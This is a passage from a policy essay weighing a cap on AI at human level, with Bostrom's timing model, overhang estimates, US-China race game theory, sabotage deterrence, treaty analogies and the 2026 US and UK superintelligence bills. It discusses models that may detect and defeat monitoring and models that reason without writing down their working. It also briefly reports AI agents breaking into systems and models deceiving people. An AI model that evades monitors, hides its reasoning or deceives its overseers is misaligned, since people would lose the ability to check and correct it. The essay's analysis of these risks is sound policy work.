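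But this advantage depends on speed and numbers as well as skill. Aguirre's limit on running speed would allow at least 25,000 linked copies of a model like GPT-4 to work at a human pace. With better models, those copies could amount to a company of 25,000 experts, and the person directing them would have much the same trouble as the slow executive. A human-level cap that ignored speed and numbers would not keep such a system under human control.

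### Why not go higher with safeguards?

OpenAI's alternative is to continue development while improving the safeguards. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it uses several layers of defence, learns from releasing systems gradually and looks for safety methods that become more effective as models improve. OpenAI's *Our principles* adds that there will be periods when developers must solve serious problems before they proceed. Under the company's November proposal, the limits could loosen as people's abilities grew.

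The strongest argument for going on with safeguards is that researchers may be unable to learn how to control more capable AI without building it. A safety method that works on today's models might fail on the next generation for a reason nobody could have foreseen. Developers who take small steps and check each one find such failures early, and a fixed cap would prevent them from gathering that evidence.

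Stacked defences are also much better than a single one if they fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each stop 90 per cent of dangerous actions and their failures are independent, one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three. If the same actions get past every safeguard, one in ten does. A model that can detect monitoring might defeat several safeguards at once, so developers can't assume the failures are independent.

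Learning from experience also requires failures that people can see and survive, and one of AISI's results raises doubts about whether people will be able to see them. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Monitors that read a model's reasoning can't check steps it never writes down. AISI still finds monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

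OpenAI and Aguirre both accept that people might one day build AI above human level safely, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. They disagree about what to do while nobody knows how to keep that control. OpenAI would continue towards the next threshold and show there that its safeguards were good enough, while Aguirre would stop before reaching it.

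Aguirre's default is safer while monitoring is getting weaker and AI is speeding up its own development. It supports a halt before AI takes over most AI research, a shift that could come before or after AI reaches human level in everything else. Small steps past the halting point would make sense only if people could still detect a failure and reverse it before the next model arrived. At Anthropic's current pace, they would have about half as much time for this as they had two years ago.

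## What would a cap cost, and could it make things worse?

About 62 million people die each year, most of them from ageing or disease. If AI far beyond human ability could prevent most of those deaths, delaying it by twenty years would result in more deaths than any war in history. Every cap that works has this drawback, however well designed.

### The price of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching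 now raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33 per cent.

People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death now (1 in 40), m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch (1 in 1,400) and r the rate at which the AI risk falls. Bostrom's equations imply that waiting is worthwhile until the AI risk has dropped to

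(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r).

If safety research cuts the risk of extinction by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and people should launch once the risk falls to 18.6 per cent. That takes eight months from a starting risk of 20 per cent, and more than nine years from 50 per cent. Slower research raises this threshold, because each year of waiting then reduces the risk by less. If research cuts the risk by only 1 per cent a year, the threshold is 69 per cent.

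The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these waiting times:

| Yearly cut in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Some results change a lot with the assumptions. If people value each later year of life 3 per cent less than the one before, the best wait at a 50 per cent risk and 1 per cent yearly progress rises from zero to 29 years. Another version of the model assumes that safety research goes fastest just after AGI arrives, when researchers can study the real system. In that version, the best choice is often to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full use. A human-level cap would stop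 development at about the same point, but under most drafts the stop would last much longer.

Including future generations matters more than any of these adjustments. Bostrom leaves them out of this paper, though he notes that his earlier work found even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Suppose advanced AI would remove every other threat to humanity's survival, those threats together have a probability b of causing extinction each year, and safety research cuts the AI risk by a fraction r each year. The chance of survival is then highest if people wait until the AI risk has dropped to b ÷ (b + r). If b is 0.1 per cent (an invented figure) and r is 10 per cent, this threshold is just under 1 per cent. Starting from a 20 per cent risk, people should wait about 29 years instead of eight months.

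In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future people and treats years of healthy life as all that living people want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and notes that Bostrom never mentions consent.

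In comments under the online version of the paper, Bostrom replied that he considers the view he analyses only one part of a more plausible view, and thinks it is worth knowing what that part implies. This is a fair defence, but it means that nobody can take the 97 per cent as advice. The model does show that a long cap would harm old, sick and poor people the most, because they have the least to lose from an early launch and the least time to wait for a safer one.

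### What AI below the cap could deliver

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that people would lose "surprisingly little" under a cap, because Tool AI can provide almost everything they want from AGI. Physics and medicine already have capable researchers, and he would give them better tools instead of replacing them. He admits that cures would arrive later and considers this a real drawback. But if AGI offered something that tools could not, humanity could still build it later, once somebody had shown how to do it safely.

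Recent results support part of this. AlphaFold, which every draft would allow, is a specialised tool that biologists use. Claude, guided by a mathematician, produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November 2026. At the time, the best models still did worse than Epoch's staff on ordinary research tasks, so a person could settle a famous open problem with an AI well below full AGI.

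But Claude is a general-purpose model, and several of the drafts would have prevented this kind of success. Miotti's treaty would forbid a model of Claude's size, and Scher and colleagues would forbid training a successor on the same scale. Aguirre's rules might allow both, perhaps with a licence. His claim is therefore more convincing for his own high limit than for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable test, because a computer can check every step of a proof. New drugs have to go through clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. Bostrom gives this as a reason to doubt that AI just below AGI would quickly reduce death rates. Trials would also delay drugs developed by a superintelligence, at least at first, so a launch would probably start saving lives later than it does in his model. Nobody has evidence that either kind of AI could stop ageing.

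If medicine made progress against ageing under a cap, far fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom tests a case in which death rates fall, before anyone launches superintelligence, to the level he expects it to bring. In one of his scenarios, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a starting risk of 50 per cent, and from 6.3 to 18 years at 80 per cent. Governments that adopt a cap therefore have good reason to spend heavily on medical research, including specialised AI for biology.

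The economic cost also depends mainly on how long the cap lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models a single AI company that finishes its most advanced system up to a year late to do more safety research. In the cheapest version, customers lose about half the value of the company's services over the first two years, but 4 per cent over five years. In a more cautious version, the company serves no customers until development ends, so they lose all of the value over the first two years and 13 per cent over five.

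A permanent cap would lose more. Gan assumes that the most advanced system makes services about three times as valuable as the system at the start of the period does with the same computing power. A cap that stayed at the starting level would give up that gain forever. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and nobody has measured them.

### Who watches, and who keeps the best AI

Enforcing a global cap would require knowing where the world's AI chips are and stopping people from misusing them. Bostrom fears that the system built to do this could push the world toward totalitarianism. A tight global regime would also leave no country free to keep developing AI, so if the regime were a mistake, nobody outside it could show that.

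The less compute a dangerous model needs, the more intrusive the monitoring has to be. While such a model needs thousands of chips, inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of data centres and leave people's own computers alone. This gets harder over time. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and warns that compute limits would stop being workable if a dangerous model needed only a single consumer chip.

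A good gaming card might do about 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 3 × 10²¹ in a year. A model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train could be trained on one such card in a year if training methods became about 30,000 times as efficient. That would take a little over nine years if efficiency tripled every year, under six if it grew sixfold and two and a half if it grew sixtyfold. These are rough extrapolations, and gains that large may not work on a single card. But a government that wanted to keep a cap for decades would eventually have to restrict research, monitor private computers or let the cap fail. A cap that lasted only a few years would need much less surveillance.

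Some plans would also exempt the enforcer from the cap. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a worldwide ban on AI development above a compute threshold, except inside an international body called MAGIC. MAGIC would then have the world's most capable AI and no lawful competitor. Countries with little influence over MAGIC would have to trust those with more. The exemption also weakens the case for the ban, since an international laboratory has no special knowledge of how to control superintelligence.

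This objection applies to the exemption, not to caps in general. Miotti's draft treaty doesn't mention MAGIC, and a treaty doesn't have to give its inspectors a laboratory. Chips that need regular permission to run create a less obvious version of the problem, because whoever grants the permission could also switch off a newspaper's or an opposition party's AI. Requiring signatures from several governments would stop any one of them from doing this alone, but it wouldn't protect anyone all of those governments disliked.

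Power could become even more concentrated without a cap. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that a company a year behind stays about a year behind while progress is steady, but that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, the first company to reach that point could end up many years ahead of the rest, measured by today's pace of progress. Aguirre similarly argues that AI able to replace people would concentrate power in companies, governments or the AI systems themselves.

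He concedes that preventing AGI would not by itself spread power widely. To help do that, he suggests publicly owned AI, a national fund that holds shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. Releasing model weights to everyone would be simpler, but people could then remove the safeguards. An inspectorate that can count chips but cannot train models seems much less dangerous than a company or an army with superintelligence, though it would be no safer than they are if it had its own superintelligence.

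### Progress stored up behind the cap

Under a cap on models, factories can still make chips and researchers can still develop new ideas. Writers on AI call the stock that builds up an "overhang". If the cap ends after years of this, developers could use the whole stock at once. AI might then improve as much in a few months as it otherwise would have over several years, which would leave people little time to notice problems.

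Gan's model shows how strong the effect could be. In the scenario, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. A company's computing power doubles every six months, even while development is paused. Research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a company that stops for a year restarts twice as fast. From Gan's equations, the time needed after a pause of d months at the start of this period is

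months = 12 × log₂(2^(d/12) + 1.83) − d.

| Length of pause | Time needed afterwards, if chips keep accumulating | If the stock of chips stays fixed during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1 year | 11 months | 18 months |
| 2 years | 6½ months | 18 months |
| 5 years | 1 month | 18 months |

After a five-year pause with no limit on chips, a year and a half of change would happen in about a month. The calculation leaves out the ideas researchers would accumulate during the pause, which would shorten the time further.

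In the model, freezing the stock of chips removes the effect of extra hardware entirely. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point about physical limits, since better software is no use until there are enough chips and power to run it. In its illustration, superintelligence needs a hundred times the compute of AGI, and the available compute grows at 25 per cent a year, so the increase takes about 18 years. If the stock of chips were already ten times what AGI needs, the wait would fall to about nine years, and if it were a hundred times, there would be no wait.

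A chip limit has its own drawback, because people need chips to run the AI that a cap allows. Scher and colleagues would close only the factories that inspectors can't monitor. Chips could keep accumulating in declared data centres, so their agreement would need a limit on total production to avoid an overhang.

New AI methods are harder to restrict than chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogues recent algorithmic improvements and estimates how many of them researchers could have developed under various compute limits. It concludes that such limits alone probably wouldn't dramatically slow the development of new methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) acknowledges that a halt might also have to restrict research into better methods.

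Under a compute cap, though, many of these ideas would never build up, because developers would use them straight away in training runs below the limit. AI would keep improving gradually, which would erode the cap, as described earlier, but also make a later jump smaller. The ideas left unused would be those that help only very large runs, and some of them would fail when tried. A limit on ability would leave more ideas unused, because developers could not apply an improvement once their models reached the limit.

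Governments can also repeal a cap in stages. Gan calculates that a company using half its computing power for research before a one-year pause could return to its original pace with an eighth of the larger stock it would have afterward, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. After five years of accumulation, the same pace would require only about 1/2,000 of the stock, so inspectors would have to make sure that almost none of the other chips were being used for forbidden research. Staging therefore works much better after a short pause or with a limit on chips.

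If a cap lets chips accumulate, a country that breaks it later can catch up faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a country that is six months behind and starts cheating on the first day of a pause takes 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position. If it starts after a year, it takes 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The longer the pause has lasted, the less time the other country has to find out and respond. This is a weakness even in a cap that its members never intend to repeal, since a breach could come at any time.

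Stored-up progress could also make development safer. In Gan's model, part of the danger builds with each month that a risky system is in use, so a company that advances faster after a pause spends fewer months at the most dangerous levels. A one-year pause at the start of the 18 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to just over 70, even if researchers learn nothing while they wait, but a pause that begins after about month 13 raises it. This result assumes that a given advance is no more dangerous when it comes quickly, which people who fear a sudden jump dispute. Gan acknowledges that the result could reverse if faster progress made each step riskier.

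### Work that moves elsewhere

A cap may change who builds dangerous AI without preventing it. Bostrom warns that work could go underground, or move to less careful developers and less cooperative states. An exemption for national security would shift the work into military projects, where outsiders see less and safety work may be worse. Much of the research needs little equipment. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* suggests that countries subject to American export controls probably already have enough chips to keep improving their AI methods.

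A limit that binds only the leading country can increase the overall danger. Gan tests two national rules in a model where a rival keeps racing. One rule limits the risk a company may take each month, and the other makes companies use older AI models for their research. Both reduce the chance that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raise the overall chance of one. They slow the leader late in development, which lets the rival catch up when AI is already very capable, and Gan assumes that the rival's safety knowledge grows only half as fast as the leader's.

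In the same scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent if both countries race and 27 per cent if both pause for a year and continue their safety research. These numbers depend on a very high assumed risk, but the comparison shows why displacement is a strong objection to a cap in one country and a much weaker objection to a cap that includes every country that can build frontier AI.

A rival may also slow down when the leader stops, because it has less to copy. In Gan's calibration, the country that is behind takes 12 months to close a gap that the leader covered in six. Gan took the 12 months from an earlier forecast and worked backwards to estimate that the country initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries, so the figures are weaker evidence than they look. But the slowdown is plausible, especially if the leader also stops publishing its methods and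 guards its models against theft.

No agreement can rule out a hidden project. Such a project would have fewer chips and researchers and no paying customers, so it would probably progress more slowly than today's leading companies. It would also have no outside testers, and its mistakes might stay secret. If a cap postponed a dangerous system from 2029 to 2035, the delay would help only if researchers elsewhere used those six years to improve safety and defences. A cap that drove away careful developers and also stopped their safety research would be worse than no cap.

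### Is it too early?

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who led AI research at Meta for many years, compares a treaty on superintelligence with banning jet engines in 1920. The first jet aircraft flew in 1939, so lawmakers in 1920 would have had nothing to inspect and no idea which designs would be dangerous. In a 2024 post on X, LeCun argued that nobody in 1925 could have made long-haul jet airliners safe because their engines didn't exist yet, and that decades of careful engineering later made these airliners very safe. He added that nobody yet had even the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

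The comparison was more persuasive in 2024 than it is now. OpenAI's agents have since broken into another company's systems, and AI appears to have roughly doubled the speed at which Anthropic improves its models. Regulators now have real systems and failures to study. LeCun could reply, perhaps correctly, that a program which proves theorems still understands the physical world less well than a cat does, but a system doesn't need a cat's abilities to attack computers or speed up AI research.

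If LeCun is right that today's methods won't produce human-level AI, a cap on ability would barely restrict developers using those methods, because they would never reach it. A compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, however, would immediately forbid useful new models, whether or not they were on the way to superintelligence. It could also miss the kind of AI that LeCun expects to succeed, if that needed much less training compute. His objection is therefore stronger against a low compute cap than against a cap on ability.

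The comparison with aircraft also assumes that people can learn from accidents. Engineers can study a crashed airliner and fix the next aircraft, but people might not get a second attempt after losing control of a superintelligence. Governments have sometimes restricted a technology before it was widely used, as with a 1995 protocol that bans laser weapons designed to blind people. That was easier than capping AI would be, because the protocol covered one narrow kind of weapon and left useful lasers alone.

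Acting too early carries a political risk. Bostrom points out that if a pause comes before it is needed, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another later. Warnings that seem to come to nothing can also discredit the people who gave them. Ord expects the dangers to become easier to see as AI improves. People now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous, but nearer the threshold they could observe what existing systems do. Waiting for that evidence works only if progress is gradual enough for governments to react, and a treaty might take years to negotiate.

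Governments could reduce both risks by preparing to enforce a cap before they impose one. A register of chips and a trained inspectorate would cost far less than a ban on new models, and would not hold back medical research. If LeCun turned out to be right, countries would have paid for some unnecessary inspections, but if he was wrong, they would already have a record of where the chips were when the danger became obvious.

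## Would rival states agree, and how far have governments moved?

A cap that bound only one country could help its rivals catch up, so an international agreement would need the United States and China before anyone else. Each government would weigh keeping the agreement against breaking it, based on what it expected the other to do.

### The race as a game

Suppose two governments can each race towards superintelligence or hold back. In this illustration, the winner of a race gets 10 points, the loser gets none, and both lose 100 if there is a catastrophe. If both hold back, each gets 5 points, because it keeps today's AI and its rival isn't pulling ahead.

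If a country that races alone has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, its expected payoff is

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p.

This is more than 5 only if p is below 5 ÷ 110, or about 4.5 per cent. A government that put the risk at 10 per cent would expect to lose a point by racing alone, even though it was certain to win. The threshold depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. If a catastrophe meant losing 10,000 points instead of 100, racing alone would be worthwhile only if the risk were below about 0.05 per cent.

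The calculation changes if the rival is going to race anyway, because holding back then means losing and removes only part of the danger. Say that one racer creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and two racers create 12 per cent, since competition makes both less careful. Each of two racers has an even chance of winning. One government's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
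|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | −10 |
| Race | −1 | −7.6 |

Each government does best by copying the other, so neither gains by starting to race while both are holding back. But once both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone, although each would be 12.6 points better off if both had held back. Two governments that agree AI is dangerous can therefore still end up racing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

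A government's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks it is that its rival is really holding back. With these payoffs, it should hold back if it puts that chance above 29 per cent. The next table shows how this threshold changes with the risk, assuming that a second racer always adds a fifth to that risk.

| Chance of catastrophe with one racer | Trust in the rival needed to make holding back worthwhile |
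|---|---|
| 3% | No amount is enough |
| 5% | 88% |
| 10% | 29% |
| 20% | None |

Verification matters most in the middle rows. At a risk of 5 per cent, an agreement lasts only if inspections are good enough to make each side almost sure that the other will comply. Governments also need more trust if they fear the winner. If defeat in the race meant losing 20 points instead of nothing, perhaps because the winner would dominate the loser, the trust required at 10 per cent risk would rise from 29 to 66 per cent.

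The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. Even a country that trusts its rival to hold back gains by racing, but penalties can remove that gain. At a risk of 3 per cent, racing alone is worth 6.7 points, while keeping the agreement is worth 5. If inspectors caught a cheat before the finish slightly more than a quarter of the time, and the cheat then ended up with nothing, cheating would be worth less than 5 points on average.

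The two governments may also disagree about the risk. A government that puts the risk at 3 per cent will race unless something deters it. If its rival puts the risk at 10 per cent but expects it to race, the rival's best response is to race too, so one government with a low estimate is enough to start a race.

In a commentary for the defence institute RUSI, the former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026) argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban, because no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that nobody can control. That is right for governments that share his view of the danger, but President Trump sees it differently. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes him telling the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and that the United States would keep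 its lead over China. A president who thinks this way will hold back only if he sees new evidence of danger or faces a real prospect of being caught and penalised.

### A coalition led by the United States and China

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI would begin with those two countries and admit others later. MIRI's *Summary* explains how the agreement is meant to get and keep their cooperation.

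It would let members keep existing models and most narrow AI, and each would learn a good deal about what the others were doing. In the game, benefits like these raise the value of mutual restraint. If that value were 7 points instead of 5, a state would do better by racing alone only at a risk below 2.7 per cent.

Countries outside the coalition would find it hard to buy advanced AI chips. The coalition's technical body would have to approve sales of these chips and of the machines that make them, and it could presumably refuse sales to a country that had not signed. This would put strong pressure on most countries to join, but less on China if it could build its own complete chip supply chain.

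MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, and that each start tracking its own chips and research. Next, they would set up secure channels between senior officials, share information about their most powerful systems and warn each other before large training runs. After these steps, they would negotiate limits and jointly test ways to verify them.

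The two governments give up little in the early steps, and each step provides some evidence about whether the other side keeps its word. A government in the middle rows of the trust table lacks that evidence. But gradual steps take time, and frontier developers would keep improving their models until the limits took effect.

A member suspected of a violation would have five days to answer an inquiry. If the Executive Council confirmed the violation, it could require more monitoring, restrict the member's AI work, make it give up hardware or call for sanctions. If members had credible evidence that any state or group, inside or outside the coalition, was trying to build superintelligence, they could freeze assets, restrict trade, deny visas or go to the UN Security Council.

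The agreement would permit narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. Except in an emergency, the attacker would have to try everything else first. It would also have to limit harm to others, explain its reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work stopped. The Council would later review whether the attack had been necessary and proportionate.

These steps are much better suited to a small country or a rogue company than to either founder, since each founder could veto a finding against itself or a challenge inspection. If the United States or China violated the agreement, the other's only remedy would be to act alone or leave. The agreement would add evidence, procedure and a public duty to give reasons, but enforcement between its two most important members would still depend on what each could do to the other.

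A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, and the coalition could use that time to make sure the member did not keep the means to build superintelligence. A small country might accept this, but if the United States or China had decided to leave in order to race, it would probably not hand over its chips first.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of restraint that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw that the rival was about to use AI to dominate the world. The government might start with spying and with hacking that covertly spoiled a training run, and could go as far as bombing data centres.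 Since each side knows this, both should be deterred from trying to dominate.

They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already describes the great powers' position. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments say in advance how they would respond to a threatening project, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

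Sabotage has slowed weapons programmes before. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and in June 2025 both countries bombed Iran's nuclear sites. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union, which both had them, never bombed each other's weapons plants.

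The game shows when the threat would be believable. Suppose that an attack has an even chance of ending the rival's project and restoring mutual restraint, and a 5 per cent chance of starting a war as bad as an AI catastrophe. If a rival racing alone creates a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, the other government expects to lose 10 points by leaving it alone and about 7.4 by attacking. If the risk is 3 per cent, it expects to lose 3 points by leaving the rival alone and about 4 by attacking. So a government that didn't think AI was very dangerous would not attack unless it greatly feared losing the race, and the threat would not deter a rival that knew this.

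A second weakness is timing. Under nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack everyone can see, but a state sabotaging a rival's AI project has to act beforehand, guessing how close the rival is. Even METR's evaluators, with access to Anthropic's internal data, found much of the evidence ambiguous. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less, so it might strike a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Falling compute requirements would also make its targets smaller and more scattered.

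Deterrence would not set a fixed ceiling on AI either. It discourages a sudden bid for dominance, but if the great powers advanced at a similar pace, AI could pass human level without provoking any of them. Deterrence seems more useful as a reason to negotiate, because two governments that expect to sabotage each other's data centres have something to gain from inspections.

### Two older treaties

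MIRI modelled the first article of its draft on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine do today. The treaty is only part of the reason, since American protection and pressure also kept several allies from building bombs, but it is the best evidence that most of the world can agree to forgo a powerful technology.

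The terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were easier for the leading states to accept than a cap on AI would be. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in return got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five recognised nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. Those five kept their weapons, whereas a cap on AI would require the leading countries to stop first. The treaty is therefore some evidence that other countries would join an agreement between the United States and China, but very little evidence that those two would reach one.

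The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows that a determined government can leave and build a bomb. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Members need give only three months' notice, which helps explain why MIRI's draft would require a year and have the coalition remove dangerous equipment in the meantime. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built weapons. The world has so far survived four nuclear powers outside the treaty, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single country outside an AI agreement could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

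The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much worse. It bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to create it and then expanded its own bioweapons programme, much of it in Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug maker. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed.

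Some of the scientists involved later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. But the United States had ended its offensive programme before the treaty, so this was the outcome expected in a stag hunt when the players don't trust each other. A ban on AI research would resemble this treaty more than the nuclear one, because small teams can hide the work and much of it has peaceful uses. It would therefore need the whistleblowers and resident auditors that Scher recommends.

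### Bills to ban superintelligence

No legislature had passed a ban by early December 2026, but members of the American Congress had introduced one, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and members of the British Parliament had introduced another, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. The table compares the two.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Alex Sobel, a Labour MP |
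| Introduced | 23 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 |
| What it forbids | AI that beats people in most domains or tasks, or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | AI that could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
| Treatment of compute | Temporary pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | The government tracks large suppliers; no fixed threshold |
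| Longest prison term | 20 years | Life |

The American bill comes closest to a human-level cap, but its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, raised the threshold between announcing it and introducing it. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, published at the start of September, describes a ban on AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That was close to Miotti's definition and might have covered chat assistants already on sale. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text introduced three weeks later covers systems that beat people in most domains. That would permit AI at human level and forbid AI above it, though a court would still have to decide which domains to count and which people to compare the system with.

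The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is ten times the one Scher and colleagues want and a hundredth of Aguirre's. If training methods kept improving sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today could be trained within the limit in about 15 months, which leaves little time to set up the department.

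Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Existing models have deceived people, so if courts read this clause literally, it could ban far more systems than the definition of superintelligence covers.

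A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. The government would also have to seek international agreements and use tools such as export controls to stop superintelligence elsewhere. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the tech industry, object to a compulsory pause at home without such an agreement. They have a point, because development could move abroad, though the bill does seek a worldwide ban.

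Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of leading AI companies support the bill but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-majority Congress. One supporter, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI's safety staff, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, which wants an enforceable deal between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping, praised the sponsors but preferred a more measured approach.

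Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, have both campaigned against them. In March, Sanders introduced a separate bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) that would stop companies from building new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill would slow the growth of computing power but would not limit AI's abilities, since developers could still train better models on the chips they have. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would not limit AI's abilities either.

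The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, drafted for Britain by the campaign group ControlAI, would restrict AI systems according to whether they could neutralise or get around the state, and doesn't mention human level. A machine that surpassed every scientist would be legal if it couldn't threaten the police or the army, while one that could take over government computers might be illegal even if it was poor at most things.

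Other clauses of the draft set a much lower limit. They make it a crime to automate AI research to a substantial extent without a person approving each main stage. They also treat work designed to improve certain "precursor skills" as helping to develop superintelligence. One of those skills is breaking into computer systems without human direction. A security company in Britain that trained an AI model to find holes in its clients' networks autonomously could be committing an offence, and good intentions would be no defence. The maximum fine for a company is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

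The draft would not apply to work done wholly abroad, so it could not keep AI below a ceiling if companies moved their work overseas. To address this, clause 32 would oblige the government to seek an international ban with inspections, enforcement and ways to induce other countries to join.

Sobel told Parliament that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government does not support this bill and that ministers are instead exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November.

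ControlAI has been behind much of the British campaign. In January, the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked the group for its support when he asked ministers about their plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026). In September, ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

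Sobel is also backing a smaller measure. Writing for PoliticsHome, he describes an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would give the government a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. He accepts that this might not work on a superintelligence more capable than the people trying to switch it off. In late October the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to use a Commons debate to press again for binding rules and an international agreement (Mansfield, 2026, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*). The campaign has supporters in several parties but has not persuaded the government.

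### September at the United Nations and the White House

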